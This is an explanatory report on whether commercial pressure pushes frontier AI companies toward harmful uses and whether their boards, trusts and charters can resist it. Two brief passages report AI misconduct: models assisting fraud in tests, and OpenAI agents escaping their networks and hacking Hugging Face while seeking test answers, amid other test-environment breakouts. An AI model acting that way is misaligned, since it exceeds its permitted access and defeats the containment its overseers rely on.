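# Do commercial incentives push AI companies toward harmful uses, and have their governance structures resisted?

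## What counts as an anti-social use, and who controls an AI company

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models and sell access to them through chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and through services that other businesses build into their products. Several of these companies promised at their founding to serve the public as well as, or ahead of, their owners. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission, according to its *Our structure*, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, wrote a similar purpose into its corporate charter. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and xAI, which Elon Musk started in 2023, also made founding promises. All four now compete for paying customers, and their investors and employees gain when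 the products sell.

Critics and defenders disagree about whether that dependence draws the companies toward harmful uses, and whether the boards, trusts and charters they set up can resist it. Much of the disagreement depends on what "harmful" covers and what it means to control a company, so this report addresses those questions first.

### Costs that fall on someone else

An anti-social use is a deployment that earns a company money or market share while causing harm that falls on users or outsiders and not on the company. Economists call this a negative externality, and factory smoke is the textbook example. The definition does not depend on motive, so a company can sell an anti-social use by accident. It can also apply to a product that is good on balance. For example, a chatbot may help most of its users but leave a minority worse off in ways that never appear in the company's accounts.

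Sometimes the person harmed is the user. A chatbot might flatter a lonely customer until he relies on it, spends more hours with it and drops his friends. The company keeps a subscriber, while the customer and his family are harmed. The gravest allegations of this kind are already in court. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI faces several wrongful death suits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to self-harm and violence. The definition of anti-social use doesn't settle whether those allegations are true. But if the families win damages, OpenAI will bear part of the cost, which will change its incentive. How anti-social a use is therefore depends partly on which harms the courts make companies pay for.

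In other cases the victim is not the customer. A swindler who pays for a model to write convincing letters to pensioners brings in revenue like any other customer, and so does a government or employer that uses the model to watch people who have not agreed to it. The fraud example is plausible, since Anthropic's own research has found models assisting fraud in controlled tests, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, a news report on the company's plan to sell shares to the public. Such tests show what a model can do under conditions that researchers chose, but they are poor evidence of how often swindlers succeed with it.

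The definition also covers risk. A company that releases a model before its safeguards are ready gains weeks of sales over its rivals, but if somebody then uses the model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital bears the harm. Testing can also put outsiders at risk before the model has any customers, if the model can reach systems outside the laboratory. These risks are easy to ignore because most of the time nothing happens and the early release looks like good business. Anthropic warned prospective investors of a version of this problem, writing that its use of AI to speed up its own research may advance capabilities faster than it can develop and check the matching safeguards.

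Military work and adult content are contested cases. A system that helps an army choose targets harms outsiders by design, but people who think the army is defending them will say it prevents far more harm to outsiders than it causes. Erotic conversation sold to consenting adults may harm nobody, but critics point to dependence and to children who get past the age checks. Whether either use is anti-social depends on moral or factual disputes that the definition cannot settle.

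### Three questions about control

News reports often describe a company as "controlled by" a nonprofit or a trust without separating who appoints the directors, who receives the profit, and who can go to court if the company abandons its stated purpose. These can be three different groups of people. A body that appoints every director may have no claim on the profit, and the people a company promises to benefit may have no standing to sue over the promise.

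In an ordinary corporation, shareholders elect the directors and own the profits, and there is no public purpose for anyone to enforce. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Twitter as an example in an Associated Press story that Boston 25 News carried in November 2026. Elon Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth that, in Gadinis's view, refusing would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they had thought him the wrong man to police the public square. Stating good intentions in a prospectus does not change this. Google included the phrase "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but it was not binding on anyone.

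Lawyers can separate the three answers in several ways. A nonprofit can own or control a business. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. A purpose trust holds property to serve an aim instead of named beneficiaries, and the property can be shares with the right to elect directors. Special share classes let one holder have the votes and another receive the income.

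| Form | Who appoints the directors | Who receives the profit | Who can enforce the purpose in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | Shareholders | Shareholders | Nobody: shareholders can sue over directors' duties, but there is no public purpose |
| Company under a nonprofit parent | The nonprofit's board, if it holds the controlling votes | The nonprofit and any outside shareholders | Chiefly the state attorney general, who supervises charities and can act against the nonprofit |
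| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders, unless the charter provides otherwise | Shareholders | Shareholders with a large enough holding; users and outsiders cannot |
| Purpose trust holding shares | The trustees, as far as their shares carry votes | Depends on the shares; the trust may receive nothing | Whoever the trust document names or a court appoints, since no beneficiary exists to sue |
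| Special share classes | Holders of the classes that vote for directors | Holders of the classes with economic rights | Nobody on the strength of the shares alone; holders can defend only the rights of their class |

Companies combine these forms. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints all the directors of OpenAI Group, which is a PBC, though the *November update* from the critics at Not For Private Gain points out that the Foundation's right to dismiss them is not exclusive. The Foundation held only 26% of the equity when OpenAI completed its recapitalisation in October 2025. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and staff, former staff and other investors held the remaining 47%. Before then, OpenAI had a capped-profit structure, which limited an investor's return to a fixed multiple and sent the excess to the nonprofit. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains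 that the caps are gone and every holder now has ordinary equity, which grows in value with the company.

Anthropic uses three of the devices. It is a PBC, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that generally elects a majority of the board through a share with no claim on profits. Another class of share, also with no claim on profits, gives the founders 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. A third class, held mostly by business partners, has a claim on profits but no vote.

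Both arrangements include what amounts to a control body, meaning a board, trust or committee with legal power over a company and a duty to something other than profit. Such bodies are rare in business. According to a Fortune article about a paper by the Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, only three companies have ever put a guardian of the mission in a position to override investors: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Control also depends on who picks the body's members. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so the sitting directors usually choose their successors, and no outside electorate can vote them out.

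### Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both PBCs under the law of Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate. With PBC status alone, shareholders still elect the board and take the profit, but the directors have a different duty, which is set out in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter.

Section 365 requires the board to manage the company "in a manner that balances" the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's named benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it over the long term. The section sets no weights for these interests, so a board can claim to have balanced them whether it gives profit 90% of the weight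 or 10%.

Courts also give the result little scrutiny. Directors satisfy their duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Delaware lets a company excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty if the director had no conflict of interest, so the company can excuse the director from damages for it.

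Users and outsiders have no claim under these rules. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit, or an interest that the company's conduct affects. The families suing OpenAI are seeking compensation for a death, and a win would not oblige the board to weigh the public benefit differently.

That leaves shareholders, and section 367 limits which of them may sue. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares or, in a company listed on a stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. The current wording applies this threshold to any action to enforce the balancing duty. The older wording, in Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), covered only derivative suits, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf.

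For companies of this size, the 2 per cent threshold is far higher than the $2 million one. OpenAI is unlisted, and investors valued it at $1.25 trillion in its latest funding round, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Two per cent of that is $25 billion, so only the Foundation, Microsoft and a handful of very large holders, acting alone or together, could bring a case. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and closed that day at $97.17 a share, as Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* reported. At that price, about 20,600 shares are enough to meet the $2 million threshold. Going public exposed Anthropic to the stock market's demands, but it also allowed many more shareholders to sue its board over the company's purpose.

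Those investors are unlikely to be much of a check, though. The duty they can enforce also covers their own financial interests, so a shareholder could just as well sue because the board had given up too much profit for the public's sake. They will also find it hard to show that the board fell short, because the directors choose the objectives and standards for measuring the company's public benefit. Section 366 requires a PBC to report to its stockholders on that benefit at least every two years, but the company doesn't have to publish the report or use an outside auditor unless its own certificate or bylaws require it.

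A public benefit corporation (PBC) has a duty to balance profit against other interests, which protects a board that wants to turn down a profitable but harmful use but puts very little pressure on a board that doesn't. Had Twitter been a PBC, its directors could have weighed its role as a public forum against Musk's price and had a legal answer for shareholders who wanted the money. There is also almost no experience of how PBCs work under strain at the scale of the leading AI companies. The listed PBCs that the Associated Press named, including the eyewear maker Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are all far smaller.

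### Why the companies need other people's money

These governance structures would be under little strain if the companies could fund themselves. They can't, because computing power, or compute, is so expensive. Compute includes the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train a model and then run it for customers. A developer has to reserve capacity years ahead, before it knows what its next model will be able to do or who will buy it. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta can pay with money from their older businesses and borrow on long credit histories. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource* describes how younger companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have to rely on others.

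Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was just under $17 billion, twelve times what it had been a year earlier. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), it still made an operating loss of $567 million, which it attributed mainly to $5 billion of computing rented at short notice and $2 billion of non-cash charges for a donation scheme. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, as of a 10 November filing, the company had committed to spending $900.9 billion through 2045, nearly all of it on computing, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months of the end of September. At October's pace, sales would bring in about $81 billion a year.

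The company must pay most of these bills however little its customers buy. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that Reuters saw an earlier draft of the prospectus with a total of $518 billion, about 80% of which was non-cancellable or payable "regardless of usage". The company therefore cannot save much by selling less.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing, points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of it, and had positive cash flow in the first half of the year. The company was therefore not living from one funding round to the next. It still needs growing revenue or new capital, because $131 billion covers less than a third of the $451.6 billion it expects to incur on its commitments before the end of 2030. Three weeks after Mowshowitz wrote, Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion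 in its public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

OpenAI's need for outside capital is more immediate, because it could not keep operating at its present size without it. It took in about $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, excluding the shares it gives to staff. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report by The Information, citing people familiar with OpenAI's finances, that the company is on course to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027.

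Some of Anthropic's investors are also its suppliers. Amazon owns nearly 15% of the company and Google around 13%. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* reports that both also sell it computing power, resell Claude to their own customers and build rival models. Amazon therefore profits as a shareholder when Claude sells well, and Anthropic must pay it a contractual minimum as a supplier even when Claude sells poorly.

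## The case that commercial pressure wears down safety controls

Some critics argue that this need for money wears down safety controls by leading well-meaning people to test less, release earlier and overrule their safety staff more often than they meant to. These critics rarely accuse anyone of setting out to do harm. They point to three causes: managers reward what they can measure, staff and business partners profit when products sell, and rivals take customers from a company that waits. Each cause could operate without the others, so evidence against one doesn't rule out the other two.

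### Why effort follows what a company can measure

A company can count its revenue every day, but it has no similar count of the disasters its safety staff prevented. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyzes what happens when an employer can measure one part of a job but not another. A bonus for the measured part changes where workers direct their effort as well as how hard they work. For example, critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test results expect teachers to spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

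In the formal version, a builder renovates a house. The homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time but not how much care he takes over details. She pays him αx + β, where x is his measured performance, β is a fixed sum and α is the strength of the bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that an hour on either task is equally tiring, that the builder will do some work without a bonus, and that a job done without care is worthless. If α is zero, he has no reason to prefer either task, so he divides his time as the homeowner asks. If α is above zero, every hour he spends on care costs him bonus pay, so he spends none and the job is worthless. The homeowner should therefore pay a flat fee, even though she can measure punctuality well.

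That conclusion is stark because it rests on the assumption that a careless job is worth nothing. In milder cases, some bonus still makes sense, but it should shrink as the neglected task gets harder to measure.

An AI company that pays its staff partly in shares departs from this advice, because sales affect the share price far sooner than a weak safeguard does. But shares are a weak incentive for one engineer among thousands, who barely affects the price. Team targets probably influence daily work more. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), which draws on interviews with ethics staff in technology companies, describes how "North Star" metrics, the headline numbers a company most wants to raise, shaped what teams would agree to. Where the metric was user engagement, anyone proposing a change that might lower it needed almost irrefutable figures. One interviewee remembered being advised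 to get the chief executive to adopt an ethics metric as a North Star, because that "would have just changed everything".

Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to split the work, so that one person does the measurable tasks for strong rewards and another does the rest for flat pay. A separate safety team fits that description, but it also needs the authority to affect the product, which the ethics teams in *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) often lacked. Their work shrank to what existing or likely regulation covered, what affected large groups of users, and what had already become a crisis. *Minimum Viable Ethics* also reports a more hopeful case, in which a central team built fairness measures into the standard testing tools so that product teams could see them beside the business results. That works for harms that show up in ordinary user data, but it helps much less with a rare catastrophe,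 such as someone using a model to attack a hospital.

### Staff and suppliers who share in the profit

OpenAI and Anthropic both limited ordinary investors' power over their boards. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter, argues that these limits guarded against the wrong people.

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the way listed companies shed their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a clean company that he plans to run dirty. A small shareholder knows that her decision will not determine the outcome, so she feels little responsibility for it and takes the money, even if she would rather the company stayed clean. The directors expect this and adopt the dirty strategy themselves to keep the bidder away. Hart and Zingales's remedies include special voting shares and foundation-style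 boards, which take power away from shareholders.

AI companies adopted remedies of this kind, but they could not afford to pay scarce researchers and suppliers entirely in cash, so they gave them a stake in future profits. The chapter calls these parties superstakeholders, meaning people or firms other than ordinary shareholders, such as employees or partners, with a large claim on future profits and the power to press for them. Employees paid only a salary have some reason to prefer a cautious employer, because they may lose their jobs if a gamble fails and earn nothing extra if it succeeds. Employees with shares profit from a successful gamble, and they have little fear of losing their jobs because another laboratory will hire them. When OpenAI staff sold shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital in February 2024, the price valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year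 earlier, so their holdings had nearly tripled in value.

Superstakeholders can get their way without votes. Researchers can stop a company's work by leaving, and a cloud provider can stop it by withdrawing its computers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an interviewer that losing Microsoft's servers would leave the company "effectively paralyzed". The chapter suggests, as speculation, that the nonprofit board's attempt to dismiss him in November 2023 failed because of this kind of power.

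Anthropic's stock-market listing does not remove the problem. The founders' voting majority would make it hard to win the kind of hostile bid that Hart and Zingales feared, but it cannot stop engineers from resigning. It also gives the founders little leverage over Amazon and Google when Anthropic needs more computing power from them.

The argument's weak point is that people with power over a company can use it to push for safety as well as profit. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that in September 2026 some AI workers were urging their executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reported that Drake Thomas, a safety employee at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival. In November, Parekh's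 *AI* (2026) relayed an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees no longer thought their companies' most capable internal models could be released safely. The New Voice of Ukraine's summary of the same report, *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026), adds that staff accused management of putting the race ahead of safety. This is nearly the opposite of the chapter's account, in which staff with shares press a cautious board for profit.

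Safety researchers who speak to reporters may not be typical of their colleagues, and a few dozen sources can't tell us what the rest of the staff would do if a long pause halved the value of their shares. The argument is more convincing about corporate partners, which have their own shareholders to satisfy. Microsoft's share price fell when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and Microsoft then played a central part in the talks that brought him back.

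### How a rival changes the sums

Even a company whose managers, staff and investors all cared about safety would have to consider its rivals. In an invented example, two firms compete for a market worth 100. Testing a new model costs a firm 5. If both test or both skip testing, each gets 50. If only one skips, it releases earlier and takes 70, leaving 30 for the other. Each untested release causes harm of 40. The firm responsible bears a share s of that harm, perhaps through lawsuits, and outsiders bear the rest.

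Suppose the rival tests. A firm that also tests earns 50 − 5 = 45, while a firm that skips earns 70 − 40s, which is more than 45 whenever s is below 0.625. Now suppose the rival skips. Testing earns 30 − 5 = 25 and skipping earns 50 − 40s, which is again the better result whenever s is below 0.625. Below that figure, then, a firm gains by skipping whatever its rival does. If s is 0.25, the firms earn:

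| | Firm B tests | Firm B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A tests** | A earns 45, B earns 45 | A earns 25, B earns 60 |
| **Firm A skips** | A earns 60, B earns 25 | A earns 40, B earns 40 |

Both firms skip and earn 40 each, though both would have earned 45 by testing. Outsiders bear 60 of the 80 in total harm.

A single firm that kept the whole market whether or not it tested would weigh the 5 that testing costs against its share of the harm, 40s, and would test whenever s was above 0.125. Competition raises this threshold to 0.625 because a firm that skips testing while its rival tests can win market share worth 20. Between the two thresholds, both firms would gain from a binding agreement to test. Below 0.125, the firms earn more if both skip testing than if both test, and only outsiders lose, so an agreement between the firms would not help those outsiders.

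Askell (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while she was at OpenAI, treated underinvestment in safety as this kind of cooperation problem. Her suggestions included joint research and more outside oversight. The Irish Times reported that Altman told staff in September 2026 that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival laboratories. But the companies feared that an agreement to pause could create antitrust problems and that Chinese developers might overtake them.

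The example assumes that a firm wins customers by skipping tests. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models repeated competition between two developers in which an unsafe developer may be found out. If it is, nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing. That risk would deter a firm even if it paid for none of the harm. In the two-firm example with s at zero, a firm whose rival tests would do better to test too if it put its chance of being caught above about 36%.

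In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a harsher contest, in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its safety level is the chance that its AI succeeds instead of causing a disaster. The teams' enmity, e, is 0 if they don't mind who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

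A team that lowers its safety level slightly is a little more likely to win, which matters more to it when enmity between teams, e, is higher. But with n equal teams, it would have won one race in n anyway, and lowering safety makes those wins more dangerous. If nobody knows how capable any team is, these two effects balance at a safety level of µ/(en), capped at 1, which is full safety. When µ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams choose 0.2, which means an 80% chance. If there are two teams and e falls to 0.5, both take every precaution.

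Information increases the risk of disaster. In the two-team case, the chance rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risk. Rumours about a rival can spur work in real laboratories. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI researchers took on a famous mathematics problem after seeing online rumours that Anthropic had already solved it, though nothing suggests that they skipped any safety work to do so.

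In this model, a team that causes a disaster gets nothing, yet it still cuts corners because coming second also hurts it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends this idea to catastrophes that would hit every competitor no matter who caused them. Such a catastrophe doesn't affect each competitor's choice between moving now and waiting, so the prospect of even an enormous one does not slow the race.

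Other models lead to different conclusions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which high risk does stop the racing and hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. Armstrong and his colleagues, by contrast, found that ignorance of capabilities was safest. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the assumption that racing benefits the racer, arguing that it puts the racer in more danger and makes opponents more likely to race. These models show how competition could weaken safety under certain assumptions, but they cannot establish that the assumptions fit the AI industry.

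*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some evidence about how people behave in such a race. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but it added to the player's private risk, which was capped at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The planned comparison of the three groups did not support the expected difference. Unsafe choices were associated with early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind.

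That result makes it doubtful that charging firms for more of the harm (raising s) would change behaviour as neatly as the two-firm example implies. Every pair faced the same competitive set-up, so the experiment could not show whether fiercer competition leads to more unsafe choices.

### A case study of four companies

Evidence from inside the companies is harder to get. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using public material, including company policies, executives' statements, journalism and academic work. For each company, he examined its ethics structures, their authority over decisions, the competitive pressure it faced, how staff could escalate concerns, and what happened to ethical influence in the end. He reported a pattern only when several independent sources supported it.

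All four companies had published principles, review processes and staff working on responsible AI. Frimpong found that these structures often advised on decisions but lacked the authority to change important ones under time pressure. He calls this "ethics suppression" to distinguish it from ethics washing, in which a company adopts ethical language mainly for show. In ethics suppression, the committees may be real and the people involved sincere.

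Google had spread responsibility across engineering, legal, policy, product and research units, which made disputes hard to resolve. Frimpong also cites Google's dismissal of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. At OpenAI, he notes that safety researchers left and their teams were reorganised. Meta tended to respond to problems after a release instead of preventing them. Microsoft had a well-established review system and less visible conflict, but Frimpong still concludes that its controls are at risk.

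The gap between visibility and authority is a useful finding, and it matches what ethics staff described in *Minimum Viable Ethics*. But the study is much weaker evidence that competition caused the gap. Frimpong deliberately chose companies that had documented controversies and were under heavy competitive pressure, so he had no companies without these features to compare them with.

The timing is also a problem, because the dispute over Gebru broke out in December 2020, almost two years before ChatGPT set off the present race. Google already had competitors, but the later pressure can't have caused the dispute. The Microsoft example has a different problem. If open conflict at Google and its absence at Microsoft both support the theory, it is hard to say what would have counted against it.

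Frimpong acknowledges that he did all the coding himself, interviewed nobody and saw no internal records. He presents the study as a basis for theory and says his method is better suited to exploring processes than to answering specific causal questions. Rost (2026) is stricter in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a comparison of six AI governance arrangements. He warns that six cases can reveal a pattern but not its cause, and he lists findings that would refute the patterns he reports. Frimpong also cites the Harvard Law Review chapter, so the two works are not fully independent support for the same view. A better test would follow one company's release decisions as a rival's launch approached, using internal records of what the safety staff asked for and what they got.

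### Other explanations for departures and rewritten rules

Much of the public case against the companies relies on researchers resigning and companies changing their safety rules, but either can happen for reasons unrelated to commercial pressure.

People often leave fast-growing companies, and AI researchers have plenty of other offers, so their reasons for leaving are often mixed or unclear. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* covered two resignations in the same week of February 2026. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its exploration of advertising in ChatGPT, which she thought would give the company a reason to maximise engagement and make users more dependent. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that the world was in peril and that it was hard to make sure principles truly guided actions. He could have been referring to commercial pressure or to many other things.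 Hitzig's statement is better evidence because she named a decision and predicted its effect, which other people can check.

Resignations are also a poor measure of how much safety work remains, because outsiders see the departures but not most of the work. The Vanguard's *Balancing Act* reports that Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote that many of the company's staff worked on safety and that most of their work went unpublished. That is one person's impression, and he also described a small team building the coding product Codex in a seven-week sprint, which critics could cite as an example of commercial pressure.

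Most of the argument about rules concerns safety frameworks, a company's own published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards. A company that wrote its framework before it had built the models in question had to guess which tests would matter, and some of those guesses will have been wrong. In the two-firm example, testing is worthwhile because it costs 5 and prevents harm of 40. If a test catches nothing, a company that drops it saves the 5 without making anyone less safe.

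Companies can also defend a looser rule by arguing that restraint only hands the market to a less careful rival. In the example, this is partly true. A firm that tests alone loses 20 of its market, and its rival's release still causes 40 of harm, but the firm's own testing prevents the other 40.

Outsiders can seldom tell whether a dropped test was useful, because critics find safety as hard to measure as managers do. They can learn more from the circumstances of the change. They have good reason to be suspicious if a company relaxes a rule just before the rule would have delayed a launch, or if the new version leaves the decision to the people who want to release the product. The company has a much better defence if it publishes evidence that the old test did not work and replaces it with one that outsiders can repeat.

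## The case that the market rewards responsible deployment

Defenders of the AI companies agree that competition shapes what each firm does, but they think it can also favour caution. If a developer with a reputation for safe products wins customers and staff from careless rivals, those rivals will have to improve. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a company spokesperson said Anthropic had tried "to make safety something on which AI companies compete".

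### How caution could pay

Anthropic first has to be among the leading developers. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reported in 2023 that the company believed it could not lead on safety through theory and papers alone, and had to build advanced models itself. Researchers need a capable model to test whether they can train deception out of one. Commercial success should then bring influence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes the company's size will help him steer the industry, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*.

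A reckless company would also build more powerful models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril* calls this a paradox, since more powerful models are also more likely to act in dangerous ways. The strategy therefore helps only if rivals copy Anthropic's safeguards as well as its speed.

Customers could give AI companies a reason to deploy models responsibly. Amodei told Fortune that "businesses value trust and reliability", and the magazine reported that he had found "synergies" between safety work and models that companies want to buy. A firm that lets a model handle its accounts loses money when the model invents a figure, and the firm can switch to another developer. Staff could have a similar effect. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reported that when Meta offered AI researchers enormous pay, Amodei said it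 was trying to buy "alignment with the mission", which he thinks money can't buy. A developer whose mission attracts scarce researchers can hire them for less.

In the earlier two-firm example, skipping tests was tempting because a firm that skipped alone took 70 of a market worth 100. Suppose instead that customers notice the skipped tests, and the firm gets only 45 while its rival gets 55. If the rival tests, a firm earns 50 − 5 = 45 by testing and 45 − 40s by skipping, where s is its share of the harm. If the rival skips, the firm earns 55 − 5 = 50 by testing and 50 − 40s by skipping. Testing is better in both cases for any s above zero, even though testing costs as much as before.

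Customers don't have to react that strongly. If a firm that skips alone gets k, testing is the better choice whenever s is above (k − 45)/40. When s is 0.25, this holds for any k below 55, so a firm would still test even if skipping won it a few extra customers. The two versions of the example differ only in how customers respond, and evidence can help settle that.

### Gradual release and the need for capital

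OpenAI's main defence is its long-standing argument for releasing models widely and in steps, a policy it calls iterative deployment. This argument does not depend on customers preferring caution. Each release exposes failures and misuse that testers missed, ideally while the models are still weak enough to limit the damage. Schools, employers and governments also get time to adapt, which they would not have if a laboratory worked in secret for years and then released something very powerful.

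This argument is good for harms that appear quickly and that a company can correct. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, users complain and the developer retrains it. The argument is weaker for emotional dependence that builds up over years, because the company will have released several more models before anyone has measured it. It also depends on the company being willing to delay the next release when the last one goes badly. OpenAI did hold back a new model in September 2026 after poor results in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

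Spacing out releases does little about harm that occurs during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that the agents escaped their networks while looking for answers to a test.

OpenAI also argues that its mission needs capital. Taylor (2025) wrote in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the recapitalisation would let the company raise what the mission required, and that the nonprofit's stake of more than $100 billion would grow with the business. A company with years of cash in the bank can also afford to postpone a launch. Amodei made a similar point when Anthropic listed its shares, saying that its stronger finances strengthened its "resolve to do the right thing".

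But investors supplied that money because they expect a return. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School said in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that if a safety decision hurts profits, the share price will react and investors will have reason to press the company. The OpenAI Foundation has a similar conflict, because harmful sales also raise the value of its stake.

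### What business customers have rewarded

Anthropic's sales are the best evidence for the view that the market rewards responsible deployment. The company overtook OpenAI in 2026 in revenue and traction with business customers, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. More than half of the Fortune 500 were among them. Anthropic's frequent warnings about AI have not deterred large companies.

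It is much less clear whether its reputation for safety attracted them. The Los Angeles Times links the growth to Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and a useful programming tool would probably sell even if its maker had no safety mission. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports that productivity (55%) and lower costs (51%) were the leading measures of AI's success in a survey of 820 decision makers in the first half of 2026. Those answers don't prove that buyers ignore safety, since a bank may refuse to sign until its security staff are satisfied and then judge the product by the hours it saves.

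A better test is what customers do after something goes wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* points out that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and can stop spending at any time. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so the company could suffer badly if a few of them left in anger.

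From July 2026, the leading laboratories disclosed a string of incidents in which agents broke out of test environments. Anthropic's revenue still rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter. That was a sharp slowdown from the second quarter, when revenue more than doubled, but Mowshowitz blames it mainly on customers' disappointment with several Claude models at a time when OpenAI had an impressive new one. He also mentions problems over data retention and a possible seasonal dip. If he is right, customers were mainly punishing Anthropic for falling behind, which is the pressure that worries the critics.

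Anthropic is cautious about claiming that safety is profitable. Hindustan Times reports that the company told investors the returns on safety work were unclear and did not say how much it spent. Companies word prospectuses to avoid making promises, so this is weak evidence on its own. Anthropic had separately disclosed that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety during a sample week in July. That is a modest share for something the company says it competes on, although one week's computing is a crude measure and some valuable safety work needs little computing power.

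### Whether staff choose employers by their mission

The staff figures look more favourable, but they are old. TechRepublic reported May 2025 research by the investment firm SignalFire, which found that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later. The figure was 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were also eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse.

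Retention at Anthropic was barely higher than at DeepMind. The movement of employees between the companies is more striking, but SignalFire cautioned that some of it was predictable, because Anthropic was the fashionable start-up and DeepMind had a large, long-serving team to recruit from. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, so their loyalty is weak evidence about the loyalty of the thousands who joined later.

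Anthropic's staff also had a financial reason to stay. NPR put their combined equity at an estimated $232 billion after the listing, so nobody can tell from retention figures how many would have stayed for the mission alone. TechRepublic reports that mission and values often decide which offer people accept when salaries are similar. The mission therefore helps with recruiting, but a company that lost it could still recruit by paying more.

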